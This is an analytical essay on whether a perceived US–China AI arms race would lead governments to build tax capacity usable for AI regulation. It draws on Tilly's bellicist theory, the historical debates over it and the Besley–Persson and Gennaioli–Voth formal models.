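# Would a perceived AI arms race lead governments to build the fiscal capacity to regulate AI? What Tilly's theory of war and taxation predicts

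## The question and the terms it needs

Charles Tilly (1929–2008), an American sociologist and historian, argued that European rulers built tax administrations to pay for war, and that these administrations outlived the wars. His argument belongs to a family of theories, known as bellicist, that explain the growth of states by war and preparation for war. Political leaders now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) as a race their country has to win, in language close to that of an arms race. If Tilly's argument applies to AI, this rivalry should push governments to build up their revenue and administration, which would make them better able to regulate AI. Competition that seems to be an obstacle to regulation would then help make it possible.

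Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared rulers with racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. He used the word "extraction" for the ways a state acquires the means for its other activities, from plunder to regular taxation by officials, and argued that extraction leaves fiscal and accounting offices behind. He also argued that rulers did not set out to create national states and mostly did not foresee them. This helps the inference about AI, which does not require any leader to want a regulator. But the essay is about how European states formed, the French state above all, and does not discuss the regulation of industries. Tilly also acknowledged that it offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name"; the evidence was in the historical work behind it.

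### Fiscal capacity and its neighbours

Fiscal capacity is a state's lasting ability to assess and collect taxes. It consists of trained staff, records of who earns and owns what, tax law that courts will uphold, and a public that mostly pays. For example, in many countries employers report wages and send the income tax to the state before workers receive their pay, and this continues when the government changes.

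Revenue is the money a government takes in over a year, and it can jump while fiscal capacity stays the same. A government that auctions radio frequencies to phone companies takes in more money that year but is no better at collecting tax the year after. Spending can also rise without any increase in revenue or fiscal capacity, as when a government borrows to build a bridge. Even the size of the tax office is a poor guide to fiscal capacity. Tilly noted that Holland needed only a small fiscal apparatus for its high taxes, because a rich commercial economy made them easier to collect.

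The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, who formally modeled the link between war and taxation, distinguish fiscal capacity from legal capacity, the state's ability to enforce contracts and property rights. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps the deposit depends on legal capacity, because the claim is worthless unless a court will hear it and make the landlord pay.

Regulatory capacity is the authority, expertise, information and staff that a state needs to set rules for an industry and enforce them. A restaurant inspector, for example, needs the right to enter the kitchen, some knowledge of what makes food unsafe, a thermometer, and the power to close the restaurant. Money helps a state hire inspectors, but a state that collects taxes well can still employ nobody who can tell whether an AI model is dangerous. A regulator can also fund itself through fees from the firms it supervises,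 with little or no money from the treasury.

Writers on AI and state building sometimes use a broader term than fiscal capacity. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) defines extractive capacity as the ability to mobilise capital, data and other material resources from society for a country's own AI production. A government that persuades pension funds to invest in data centres has shown this capacity without collecting any tax. Evidence that a state has become better at mobilising resources for AI is therefore not by itself evidence about its fiscal capacity.

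### The race, and what regulating AI involves

A perceived AI arms race is political leaders' belief that their state is competing with a rival for decisive AI capability. The belief matters whether or not it is accurate, because leaders tax and spend according to what they believe. Tilly also thought that governments often exaggerate or invent the foreign dangers they charge their subjects to guard against.

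In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and another between the United States and China. Only the race between the two governments resembles the rivalries Tilly wrote about, though companies do most of the competing in it. That race depends heavily on compute, the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute levy would be a tax or fee on AI chips, the use of computing power, or the output of the models.

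On its policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government states its belief that America is in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." It argues that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. "Super intelligence" here means AI. President Trump ordered the change of name in September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, and noted that developers typically use the new term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

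Chinese officials reject the American description. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said in an interview at the end of September 2026 that the two countries needed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race", though he allowed that there might be competition, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). A diplomat's rejection of the phrase is weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe, and an American slogan may reflect much about domestic politics. Each government's budget is probably better evidence of what its leaders believe.

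Regulating AI takes several kinds of work. Someone has to write rules, such as one requiring developers to find out before release whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testing the model takes specialists, access to the model and a fair amount of compute. Inspectors have to check records and premises to see whether the developer did what it reported. Enforcing the rules requires the power to penalize developers that refuse to comply, through fines, court orders or a ban on sale.

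Governments need not do all of this themselves. An audit body is any organisation, public or private, that checks AI developers or their models against stated requirements. Other industries have long relied on private checkers. According to Ferguson, Underwriters Laboratories, a private product-testing organisation, made its safety certificates almost compulsory in the 1890s by getting its standards into building codes, insurance requirements and retailers' policies. He says that in American aviation, bodies outside government do much of the safety work and the Federal Aviation Administration handles enforcement. He finds no comparable system for AI in the United States. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards instead.

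### The four premises

Getting from Tilly's argument to a better-equipped AI regulator requires four things to be true:

1. The race is the right kind of threat.
2. The threat makes the state need revenue.
3. The state meets that need by building taxation.
4. Some of the result reaches regulators.

Tilly wrote that before the twentieth century, a state that put little effort into war making was likely to disappear. A government that falls behind in AI may fear something as bad, or it may fear only lower exports and a loss of prestige. Leaders use the word "race" in both cases, and it is an open question whether the milder fear would lead a legislature to build fiscal capacity as the fear of conquest did.

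A grave threat may also cost the treasury little. Kings had to pay their soldiers, but in the United States private companies build most of the data centres. Ferguson says one limit on the race is whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. If investors cover that much of the cost, a president can feel as threatened as a Bourbon king did and spend far less public money.

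Even if an AI race does require more government spending, better taxation is only one way to fund it. Tilly argues that in the short run rulers could conquer, sell off assets, or coerce and dispossess people who had capital, while regular taxation and dependable credit developed in the long run. A modern government can borrow, cut other programmes or press companies to invest. Tilly's long run lasted for centuries, and nobody knows whether an AI race would last long enough to exhaust the easier methods.

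Even if an AI race led governments to raise more revenue, they might not use it to regulate AI. Tilly argued that, other things equal, the more costly an activity was, the more organisation it left behind. Armies left military bureaucracies, and tax collection left tax offices. By the same rule, an AI race would leave behind the organisations it required, which may not include one for inspecting a country's own AI developers. American leaders currently tend to treat regulation as a hindrance. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the country's lead partly to its refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". In September, the president played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to give up the lead over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*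 (2026).

However, money raised for one purpose can end up being used for others, and Tilly gives an example. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to levy taxes only for war. Then Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell drafted the subsidy bills of 1534 and 1540, which established that the Crown could levy extraordinary taxes for other reasons too, though war remained the main cause of tax increases. If AI regulators did gain from an arms race, it might well be because governments extended taxation first justified by the race to other purposes.

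The conclusion needs all four premises, so confidence in it should be lower than confidence in any one of them. If, for illustration, someone gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, granting the ones before it, they should give all four together about 24 per cent. Even if one of the premises is false, governments may still regulate AI, since regulation has other causes. Ferguson mentions that every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, one of the industry bodies he offers as a model for AI, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. It took a domestic accident to make them join, even though the Cold War had been going on for three decades.

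### What "predicts" can mean

Whether Tilly's thesis predicts any of this depends on what "predict" means. In the strictest sense, the thesis predicts only what Tilly's own text implies. The text implies little about AI directly, and Tilly was cautious about applying his argument outside Europe. He warned that the future of Third World countries could not be read in any simple sense from the European past, because many newer states had acquired their military organisation from outside powers. Their rulers and subjects had therefore never developed the mutual constraints that came from domestic struggles over the means of war. His warning is a reason to ask how governments obtain what they need for an AI race, as well as how intense the rivalry is.

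Economists and political scientists have since derived models from Tilly's thesis, and "predicts" can refer to what those models imply. In a model like Besley and Persson's, a government that knows war may come decides how much to invest in its ability to tax, and the model shows which conditions lead it to invest more. Such a model isn't specific to Europe or to the age of cannon, so one can apply it to an AI race. The result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, some of which Tilly never made.

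The loosest sense is analogy, as in Wang's study, which openly sets aside the specific claim that war made states and keeps the broader claim that lasting outside pressure, whether military, economic or technological, drives states to build capacity. The study uses official speeches and documents since 2017 to gauge how leaders in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore see the competition over "sovereign AI", and then examines the policies and institutions that followed. Sovereign AI means AI that a country can develop with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Wang concludes that states invest more in their capacities when they perceive sharper rivalry.

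This bears on the inference because it links leaders' perception of an AI race to state building, but the choice of cases weakens the evidence. All four countries had already strengthened their capacities, so comparing them cannot show how often leaders perceive a race and build nothing. These capacities are also broader than taxation, and Wang expects states that build them for the race to be inclined to favour technological competition. A government could become much stronger in this way without becoming any better able to enforce rules on its own AI developers.

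## How preparing for war built tax systems, according to Tilly

Tilly set out the argument first in a 1985 essay on rulers as racketeers, a sketch of under twenty pages, and then in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), a book covering a thousand years. In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) regard the book as the fullest version of his theory. In both works he wanted to explain the national state, by which he meant a fairly centralised organisation whose officials control the main means of violence across a large, continuous territory. Tax offices are only one part of such a state, but they come early in his account because rulers needed money before they could do much else.

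### Four activities and what each left behind

Tilly divided what states do with organised violence into four activities, and matched each with the kind of organisation it produced.

| Activity | What the state does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminates or neutralises rivals outside its territory | Armies, navies and the services that supply them |
| State making | Eliminates or neutralises rivals inside its territory | Lasting means of surveillance and control |
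| Protection | Eliminates or neutralises the enemies of its clients | Courts and assemblies where clients can claim protection |
| Extraction | Acquires the means for the other three | Fiscal and accounting offices |

Tilly uses "state making" more narrowly than most people do. The term covers a king pulling down a rebellious duke's castle but not a king founding a university. Clients are the groups whose support a ruler depends on, which in the earlier period were mostly landlords, churchmen and the monarch's own armed retainers.

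The activities overlap. A navy that attacks the trading rivals of its country's merchants is both making war and protecting clients. Success in one activity also tends to help with the others. A ruler who had disarmed the local lords, for example, found it easier to tax the people living under them, and the taxes paid for more soldiers.

### From the battlefield to the tax office

After 1400, European rulers wanted larger, more permanent and more expensive armed forces, and their budgets, taxes and staffs grew spectacularly as a result. Rulers had to raise the money from people who had it. In 1522, for example, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent interest to step up his war against the emperor Charles V.

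At that rate the king owed 25,000 francs a year in interest, however the war went. The city government administered the loan, the first in a series of bonds backed by revenues from the capital. Borrowing therefore depended on regular revenue from the start. The French national debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, by the death of Louis XIV in 1715. Taxes rose steeply over the same period, but the Crown also went bankrupt several times and manipulated the currency. Its failure to pay the Paris bonds helped turn the city's bourgeoisie against it in the Fronde, the revolts of the mid-seventeenth century.

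People who were not officials often collected the taxes at first. The great financiers who lent to the French Crown were also its most important tax contractors, in a business that Tilly calls risky but lucrative. A king could therefore raise revenue well before he had much fiscal capacity.

Collecting taxes also brought rulers into conflict with local magnates. Outside small city-states, no monarch could govern with his own troops alone, or pay enough professionals to reach ordinary subjects. Kings relied instead on magnates, such as the Prussian junkers and the English justices of the peace, who ran their own districts with wide discretion and might join a rebellion. Tilly argues that to extract resources successfully, rulers had to eliminate, neutralise or win over these rivals. Louis XIII, on Cardinal Richelieu's advice, destroyed the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s. The Tudors broke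 up English lords' private armed bands.

Rulers bought off other magnates with honorary offices, claims on the treasury and tax exemptions. By granting exemptions, rulers gave up revenue in return for obedience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that war steadily improved taxation. Ordinary people resisted too, and the concessions they won limited what rulers could do next.

Over time, governments put their own officials into local communities and created police forces that answered to them. In his 1990 book, Tilly describes this as a shift from indirect rule, through magnates, to direct rule. The shift was slow, and Cederman and colleagues note that indirect rule dominated until the French Revolution, even in France, more than 250 years after Francis I borrowed from the merchants of Paris.

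By the end of the sequence, a state had tax agencies, exchequers, account keepers, courts and police. Tilly describes them as a by-product of preparing for war. Each step dealt with a problem created by the one before. Rulers borrowed to pay for armies, then needed revenue to repay the loans, collectors to raise the revenue, and a way to overcome the local lords who obstructed the collectors.

Tilly presents this as an idealised sequence, and a ruler could leave it early. Cederman and colleagues recount that during the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from conquered German territories that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home.

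### Why some states needed more tax collectors than others

Tilly's rule that costlier activities leave more organisation behind holds only "all other things being equal", and rulers differed most in the resources they could draw on. Brandenburg-Prussia had a small population but set out to match the armies of much larger neighbours. This was very expensive relative to its resources, and it produced an immense structure that militarised and bureaucratised much of German social life.

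The smaller and less commercial an economy was, the harder it was to tax and the more officials were needed to collect the taxes. Officials can value a merchant's cargo, which is sold at a known price in a port where they can count it, more easily than the harvest of a peasant family that eats most of what it grows. England had a large, commercialised pool of resources and, like Holland, managed with a relatively small fiscal apparatus.

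Tilly's rule therefore predicts that more effort at war leads to more extraction, and that the number of officials this takes depends on the economy. In a rich commercial economy, it may take few. The economies of the United States and China are far more commercialised than early modern Holland's, so by Tilly's reasoning either government could raise a good deal more money for an AI race without building much new tax machinery.

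A state's efforts could leave an organisation behind even when they failed. Portugal tried and failed to keep rivals of its spice merchants out of the Mediterranean, but built a massive organisation in the attempt. The type of effort also shaped the type of organisation. Spain spent centuries subduing enemies at home and ended up with an oversized royal court and law courts.

This variation is the main subject of Tilly's 1990 book, which distinguishes states by how far their rulers relied on coercion and how far on capital. Cederman and colleagues give Prussia and Russia as examples of the "coercion-intensive" path and France as an example of "capitalized coercion", a more balanced mix. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, complains that scholars keep reducing Tilly to the slogan "more war, more state". The contributor argues that this is a plausible reading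 of his early work but not of the book, which is about why European states differed so much after 990 and why they eventually converged on the national state. On the book's fuller account, whether a fiercer AI rivalry would lead to a larger state depends on what kind of economy the government can draw on and who controls the capital in it, whereas the slogan predicts a larger state regardless.

### Why taxes outlast the war

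Tilly thought that tax systems built for war rarely shrank when the war ended. He relied on Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman's idea of the displacement effect, also called the ratchet effect. Revenue and spending jump during a war, and the jump sets a new floor for both in peacetime.

His example is Britain in the Napoleonic Wars, when taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income and reached almost three times the French level. This shows that war can raise taxes sharply, but not that they stay above their prewar level, because Tilly gives no figure for the years of peace that followed. His better evidence is that debt and taxes in England and elsewhere rose enormously from the seventeenth century onward, mainly because war kept getting more expensive. Debt probably explains some of the persistence, since governments keep paying interest long after a war ends.

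Tilly also drew on the economic historian Frederic Lane, who analysed governments as businesses that sell protection. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but can extract 75 million in taxes. Lane called the extra 25 million tribute, a monopoly profit on protection. Suppose also that one merchant's share of the taxes is 10 pounds, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access to world markets. The merchant gains 5 pounds, which Lane called a protection rent. Both the prince and the merchant then have a reason to keep the arrangement going.

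In Lane's terms, if peace cuts the cost of protection from 50 to 30 and taxes stay at 75, the ratchet raises tribute from 25 to 45. The government raised that surplus for war and can now spend it on something else. If the ratchet were to fund a new regulator, the money would have to come from this surplus.

Whether a surplus appears depends on who controls the government. Lane expected a monarch to make tribute as large as possible. Officials in control would also push up the government's costs, which include their own wages. A government controlled by citizens would try to keep both costs and tribute low, so in Lane's scheme a well-functioning democracy would have little surplus to redirect. Tilly thought Lane relied too heavily on market language, in which a taxpayer is a customer who is free to refuse to pay and take the consequences. But Tilly kept the distinction between what protection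 costs and what rulers charge for it.

### Incentive and selection

Tilly used two explanations for how war could leave Europe with states that taxed well. The first is incentive, since a ruler who fears defeat has a reason to raise more money. The second is selection, since states that fail to raise enough lose their wars and their neighbours absorb them.

War can raise average tax collection by making weak states collect more or by eliminating them, and the results can look identical. Suppose ten kingdoms face the same wars, and five collect 5 per cent of national income in tax while the other five collect 15 per cent. If fear of defeat leads the weak collectors to raise their share to 15 per cent, the average rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The average rises by the same amount if none of them improves and their neighbours conquer all five, so a historian who looks only at the survivors cannot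 tell which happened.

Tilly's explanation of how building armies led to tax systems is mostly about incentives, but it also involves selection. He writes that fewer national states generally came out of each large war than had gone into it, and that after about 1500 the princes who managed to build costly forces were able to conquer new territory. The economist Richard Bean had argued that better cannon gave large, centralised states an advantage in the fifteenth century. Tilly replied that sieges with heavy artillery became common only later, and that engineers soon designed fortifications to withstand the guns. But he granted that these fortifications were expensive, and on this account that expense, more than the cannon themselves, favoured states with a larger fiscal base.

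Imitation is an incentive effect, because a ruler who copies a stronger rival is responding to a threat. Tilly quotes the political scientist George Modelski, who observed that France built up its state in confronting Spain and that Peter the Great rebuilt Russia on Dutch models. Imitation can spread tax offices across a continent without conquest.

Selection works only if losing states disappear, and Tilly saw that by the twentieth century many no longer did. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, could lend, give or sell the means of war to their clients, whose governments could then neglect their own war making and survive. In *Bringing War Back In*, Schenoni says the idea that war made the state has largely been validated, but argues that today's wars, which winners and losers both survive, have contradictory effects on state building. He adds that a defeated state can be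 rebuilt only when it faces a new external threat, which suggests that a threat can still give losers an incentive to build up the state.

Incentive also differs from conquest in that it works only if rulers perceive a threat, while conquest removes weak states whether or not their rulers saw the danger coming. A perceived AI arms race could therefore build fiscal capacity only through incentive, unless falling behind in AI could actually destroy a state.

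### Whether war did this in early modern Europe

Historians and political scientists have disputed Tilly's account even for the period it was based on. Spruyt's *War, Trade and State Formation* describes scholarship that traces how state institutions responded to economic changes such as trade and the rise of capitalism. In one version of this view, markets gave rise to cities, and state structures formed around the cities. Tilly's account is compatible with much of this, since the rulers he described depended on merchants for credit. The disagreement is over whether commerce or the military pressure to tax it came first.

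Spruyt has also criticised the idea of selection. According to Cederman and colleagues, he thinks Tilly went too far in treating war as both necessary and sufficient for state formation, because threatened states often survived by finding allies and bargaining. A small principality protected by a powerful ally could survive with a weak treasury. If this was common, many European states faced serious threats without having to build fiscal capacity.

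Gorski and Sharma, in *Beyond the Tilly Thesis*, call the picture of predatory rulers fighting total wars an anachronism. They describe a Europe of dynastic states and limited wars, in which territories merged because ruling families married and inherited. By their count, the number of dynasties fell from twelve in 1300 to five in 1610. Cederman and colleagues reply that war may have indirectly caused some of that decline, and that many royal marriages were terms of peace treaties.

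A different objection is that tax offices, on this view, developed partly under the influence of the Catholic Church. The political scientist Anna Grzymała-Busse argues in *Sacred Foundations* that the Church, the wealthiest and best-organised political actor of the Middle Ages, both competed with monarchs and gave them templates for governing. She credits its influence with the early development of fiscal offices and of chanceries, which wrote and kept official documents. She also credits papal ambitions with keeping Europe fragmented. If she is right, the Church helped create both the rivalry that Tilly takes as his starting point and some of the offices that rivalry is supposed to have produced. Dufouleur (2023), in *The ecclesiastic roots of the modern state*, points out that her argument revives an old one, and thinks it faces a number of obstacles.

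Grzymała-Busse's argument weakens the fiscal part of Tilly's theory less than it may seem to, because her evidence is mostly about where fiscal offices came from, while his is about why they grew. A king could have copied an office from the Church in the thirteenth century, and his descendants could still have expanded it many times over to pay for wars in the seventeenth. But her evidence suggests that rulers built fiscal offices faster when they had a working model to copy, and that war may have enlarged existing institutions more often than it created new ones.

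Cederman and colleagues were responding mainly to the political scientist Scott Abramson, who mapped European states from 1100 to 1790. Abramson found that the average state became smaller and that larger states were more likely to disappear than small ones, which is roughly the opposite of what selection by conquest should produce. He attributed this to economic factors such as fertile soil and the growth of towns.

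His test did not link states to the wars they fought, so Cederman and colleagues matched his maps with a list of 346 wars between states. They began in 1490, the year in which Tilly saw a new phase of coercive expansion begin. Instead of average size, they measured territorial concentration. They took each state's share of Europe's territory, squared it and added up the squares:

C = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

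The result is the probability that two randomly chosen places are in the same state. A single empire would score 1, and four equal states would score 0.25. Europe's score rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, the equivalent of going from eleven equal states to a little over four.

They then checked which states had gained land from which others, and counted a gain as war-related only if the two states had just fought on opposite sides. Prussia and Russia grew mostly through war. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war. Much of the Habsburgs' early growth came through marriage, and they later took large territories from the Ottomans. Across all pairs of states, larger states gained far more land from smaller ones in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had already gained a lot through war tended to gain more.

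The evidence for outright elimination is weaker. In Abramson's data, the number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, a drop of less than a fifth. Tilly's book gives two hundred in 1500 and as few as twenty-five in 1918, while Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives as many as 500 in 1500 and, four centuries later, 30. The starting figures differ partly because scholars disagree about which small territories were independent. Even so, most of the decline seems to have come after 1790, when much of the fiscal growth Tilly describes had already happened. Small states disappeared far more often than large ones in wartime, but large states disappeared more often in peacetime, sometimes through dynastic unions. Cederman and colleagues themselves find little support for a "Darwinian" process driven by conquest alone.

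They support Tilly's argument about territory, but their data are observational, and they concede that the evidence does not cover how these states were first founded. They also did not test whether war improved taxation. A state could win land because it taxed well, but also because it had better generals or, like Sweden in Germany, lived off what it conquered.

Karaman and Pamuk, in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, address the fiscal question more directly, using tax data for leading European states. Some of these states took full control of tax collection at home and gained capacity during the early modern period, while in others revenue stagnated or declined. All of them competed in the same system of rival powers, so rivalry alone cannot explain why only some built up their taxation. Karaman and Pamuk look instead at how rivalry interacted with each country's domestic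 politics and economy. Selection may eventually have eliminated some of the states that fell behind, but it could take a very long time. Poland, which Tilly describes as large but loosely knit, lasted for centuries before its neighbours began to divide it up in 1772.

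## When a threat makes a government invest in taxation: two formal models

Karaman and Pamuk found that states facing the same rivals did not all build up their taxation, so something besides rivalry must have made the difference. Two formal models of when a government would pay for better tax collection differ on the effect of a threat. In Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), a greater risk of future war gives a government more reason to invest. In Gennaioli and Voth's *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), it does so only if success in war depends on money. Otherwise, rulers under threat invest less than they would in peace.

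### Fiscal capacity as an investment

In Besley and Persson's model, a government has to build fiscal capacity before it knows how much it will need. The model has two periods. In each one, the government collects taxes and either spends them on a public good, such as defence, or hands the money to citizens. One of society's two groups holds power, and the other may replace it in the second period.

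People can hide their work from the tax office by moving it into the informal economy, but they earn less there. If they keep 70 per cent of their usual return, they will all move once the tax rate exceeds 30 per cent, so the government can charge at most 30 per cent. This ceiling is its fiscal capacity. The government can raise the ceiling for period 2 by spending money in period 1 on tax officials and on systems for checking compliance. Besley and Persson assume that this capacity never wears out, whereas Tilly explained such persistence with the displacement effect.

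A dollar spent on defence is worth less than a dollar left with a citizen in a safe period, but may be worth several times as much under threat. The government learns the value of defence in period 2 only when that period arrives, so it has to invest based on the odds.

The simplest case is a neutral planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Under threat, the planner taxes up to the ceiling and spends the money on defence. In a safe period 2, the planner leaves the money with taxpayers. In simplified notation, the planner keeps investing in fiscal capacity until

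(V₂ − 1) × Y₂ = V₁ × C

V₂ is the expected value, in period 2, of a dollar the government can collect. Subtracting 1 accounts for what the dollar would have been worth to the taxpayer. Y₂ is national income, which determines how many extra dollars a higher ceiling lets the government collect. C is the cost of raising the ceiling by one more step, and V₁ is the value of a public dollar in period 1, when the government pays that cost. The left side is the gain from one more step, and the right side is its cost. The first steps are almost free and each further step costs more, so a larger gain leads to more investment.

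Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a threat that makes a public dollar worth 3 private ones in period 2. Otherwise the planner leaves the dollar with the taxpayer, where it is worth 1. V₂ is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.40, so the expected net gain is 0.40 for each dollar of capacity. If the chance of a threat doubles to 40 per cent, the net gain doubles to 0.80.

The published article's formula for the net value of public funds gives 0.60 in the first case because it omits part of what the taxpayer gives up. The article's own payoff function and the investment condition in Besley and Persson's (2007) working paper of the same title both include that loss and give 0.40.

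### Future need and present need

According to the article's fifth proposition, a higher expected need for defence in the future raises investment in fiscal capacity, which is how Besley and Persson make sense of Tilly's argument. But a pressing need for defence today lowers that investment, because money spent on training tax inspectors can't be spent on the army. Accounts of war and taxation tend to mention only the first effect.

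In the example, suppose the chance of a future threat is 40 per cent and a threat has also arrived today, so a dollar is already worth 3. The net gain is still 0.80, but each dollar invested costs the planner 3 dollars' worth of welfare. The gain per unit of cost falls to 0.80 ÷ 3, or about 0.27, which is lower than the 0.40 from a future threat half as likely with no emergency today.

In this model, the best time to build fiscal capacity is a quiet period in which leaders expect danger later. A long rivalry without fighting could be such a period. But if leaders believe the next year or two will decide an AI race, the model predicts that they will spend public money on the race and leave the tax system as it is.

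The second half of the proposition fits the historical record poorly. The article itself mentions that Britain introduced its first income tax in 1798, during its wars with France, and the United States in 1861, during the Civil War. Yasar (2020) measured investment in fiscal capacity by the yearly change in tax revenue as a share of national income. In every country examined except the United States, this measure tended to rise towards the end of a war, and Yasar concludes that the earlier models are inconsistent with the data. The measure is imperfect because a government can also collect more by using its existing capacity more fully. In Besley and Persson's model, taxes reach the ceiling as soon as war breaks out, but real governments may take years to reach it.

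Much of the mismatch probably comes from Besley and Persson's assumption that the chance of a threat in period 2 does not depend on whether there is one in period 1. A government at war has good reason to expect to need money next year too. In the example, if a dollar today is worth 3, the gain per unit of cost exceeds the original 0.40 once the chance of a threat next period is above 60 per cent. A war that looks likely to continue could therefore lead to more investment than a distant danger in peacetime.

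The model also leaves out government borrowing, so each period's taxes have to cover that period's spending, including the cost of building fiscal capacity. A government that can borrow cheaply could pay for both an army and a better tax office, so its immediate spending needs would limit its investment in capacity less.

### When the government serves one group

Real governments favour their supporters, which makes the ability to tax dangerous to whoever loses power. *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (Besley and Persson, 2009) shows this with a simpler version of the model. The population is split into two equal groups, and the group in office cares only about its own members. If the government collects a dollar per head and gives it all to its own half, each member receives 2 dollars. It therefore spends on defence only when a dollar of defence is worth more than 2 dollars, and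 otherwise taxes its opponents to pay its supporters.

The expected value of a public dollar to the group now in office is

V₂ = (chance of a threat × value of defence under threat) + (chance of no threat × chance of keeping office × 2)

The group invests only if V₂ is above 1. Suppose defence under threat is worth 3 and the group has a 20 per cent chance of keeping office. If the chance of a threat is 20 per cent, V₂ is 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92, and the group invests nothing because it would mostly be building a tax system for its opponents to use against it. If the chance of a threat rises to 40 per cent, V₂ is 1.20 + 0.24 = 1.44, and the group invests.

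A shared danger can therefore lead a government to build a tax system that its opponents will probably inherit, because both groups will want the money spent the same way when the threat comes. Besley and Persson call this a common-interest state, as opposed to a redistributive state, in which the government uses taxes to move money from one group to the other. A welfare programme that benefits everyone could have the same effect as defence.

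A group certain of keeping office would invest even without a threat, because V₂ would be 2. It would then use the capacity to take money from its opponents. An increase in fiscal capacity is therefore weak evidence that a government is responding to danger.

### Does a better tax system lead to better regulation?

Besley and Persson find that fiscal capacity and legal capacity are usually complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worth building. This is the most useful result for anyone hoping that an AI race will help regulators. They derive it from how lending works. Some people have better investment projects than others and need to borrow, but lenders will lend only against collateral that a court would let them seize. Better courts therefore move more money into good projects, which raises national income.

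Higher national income makes fiscal capacity more valuable. If national income is 100, raising the tax ceiling by 10 percentage points brings in up to 10 more in revenue. If better courts have raised income to 110, the same change brings in up to 11.

A government that can tax more also gains more from improving its courts. Suppose that better courts would add 10 to national income and that a public dollar is worth 3 private dollars. If the government can tax 10 per cent of the addition, it collects 1, worth 3, and citizens keep 9, for a total of 12. If it can tax 30 per cent, it collects 3, worth 9, and citizens keep 7, for a total of 16. A threat that leads a government to invest in taxation should therefore lead it to invest in courts too, even though courts do nothing to defend the country.

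The result holds only if V₂ is high enough for the government to want more fiscal capacity. A government that fears what its successors would do with the tax system may still improve the courts without expanding its capacity to tax.

The spillover from taxation to courts can happen without anyone intending it, which makes this the best theoretical support for the idea that money raised for an AI race would end up strengthening regulation. But the result depends on legal capacity raising the income that the government can tax. Enforcing contracts raises that income, while the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model may reduce it, at least in the short run.

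If AI regulation lowers companies' taxable income, the argument can reverse, because a government that is better at taxing those companies loses more revenue by restraining them. A safety rule that lowers their taxable income by $10 billion costs the treasury $1 billion at a tax rate of 10 per cent and $3 billion at 30 per cent. The spillover would still occur for rules that increase income over time, for example by preventing accidents or making customers more willing to trust AI products. Whether AI regulation raises income as contract enforcement does is an empirical question that the model does not address.

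Besley and Persson describe two other links between taxation and regulation. In a footnote, they point out that a well-functioning audit system both helps markets work and makes people and companies easier to tax, though they leave this out of the model. Reliable records of who owns and uses AI chips could likewise help both a tax office and a regulator, although financial auditors would not know how to test an AI model. In an extension of their simpler model, Besley and Persson also find that a government with little fiscal capacity may regulate badly on purpose, because it can reward its supporters by protecting them from competition. With better taxation it could pay them instead, so fiscal capacity may remove this motive for bad rules, though it doesn't itself give the government a reason to regulate well.

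Besley and Persson also compared their predictions with data from around a hundred countries. Countries that spent more of the years from 1816 to 1975 in external wars scored higher on all four measures of fiscal capacity and on three of the four measures of legal capacity. The correlation is weaker within regions of the world, so much of it comes from differences between regions such as Western Europe and Africa. Besley and Persson do not claim to have found a causal effect. They warn that states that disappeared are missing from the data, and that strong states may have been more inclined to go to war.

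### When money decides the outcome

Gennaioli and Voth doubt that early modern war was a shared interest, since princes often fought for glory and personal power. They also point out that war was common long before states could tax well. A great power was at war in 95 per cent of years in the sixteenth century and only 78 per cent in the eighteenth, yet strong states emerged in the later period. They argue that the military revolution (the shift to gunpowder, expensive fortifications and standing armies) made money matter more for winning.

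Their model has two countries, each with a self-interested ruler. Local magnates collect the taxes in every district and keep them. A ruler can take over a district's taxes by crushing its magnate or buying him off, and starts where resistance is weakest, so each further district costs more. The cost of raising revenue R is

cost = c × R²

where c is larger in countries with deeper internal divisions. With no prospect of war, the ruler collects R in each of two periods, and the best choice is R = 1/c. A country that is twice as divided, in this sense, raises half as much.

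Now add a risk of war. If war comes, both rulers spend their first-period revenue on fighting, and the winner takes the second-period revenue of both countries. The chance of winning depends on how much revenue each ruler has and on λ, which measures how sensitive victory is to money. If the armies are the same size, the chance that a ruler wins is

r^λ ÷ (r^λ + 1)

where r is the ruler's revenue divided by the rival's. When λ is zero, revenue makes no difference and each side wins half the time.

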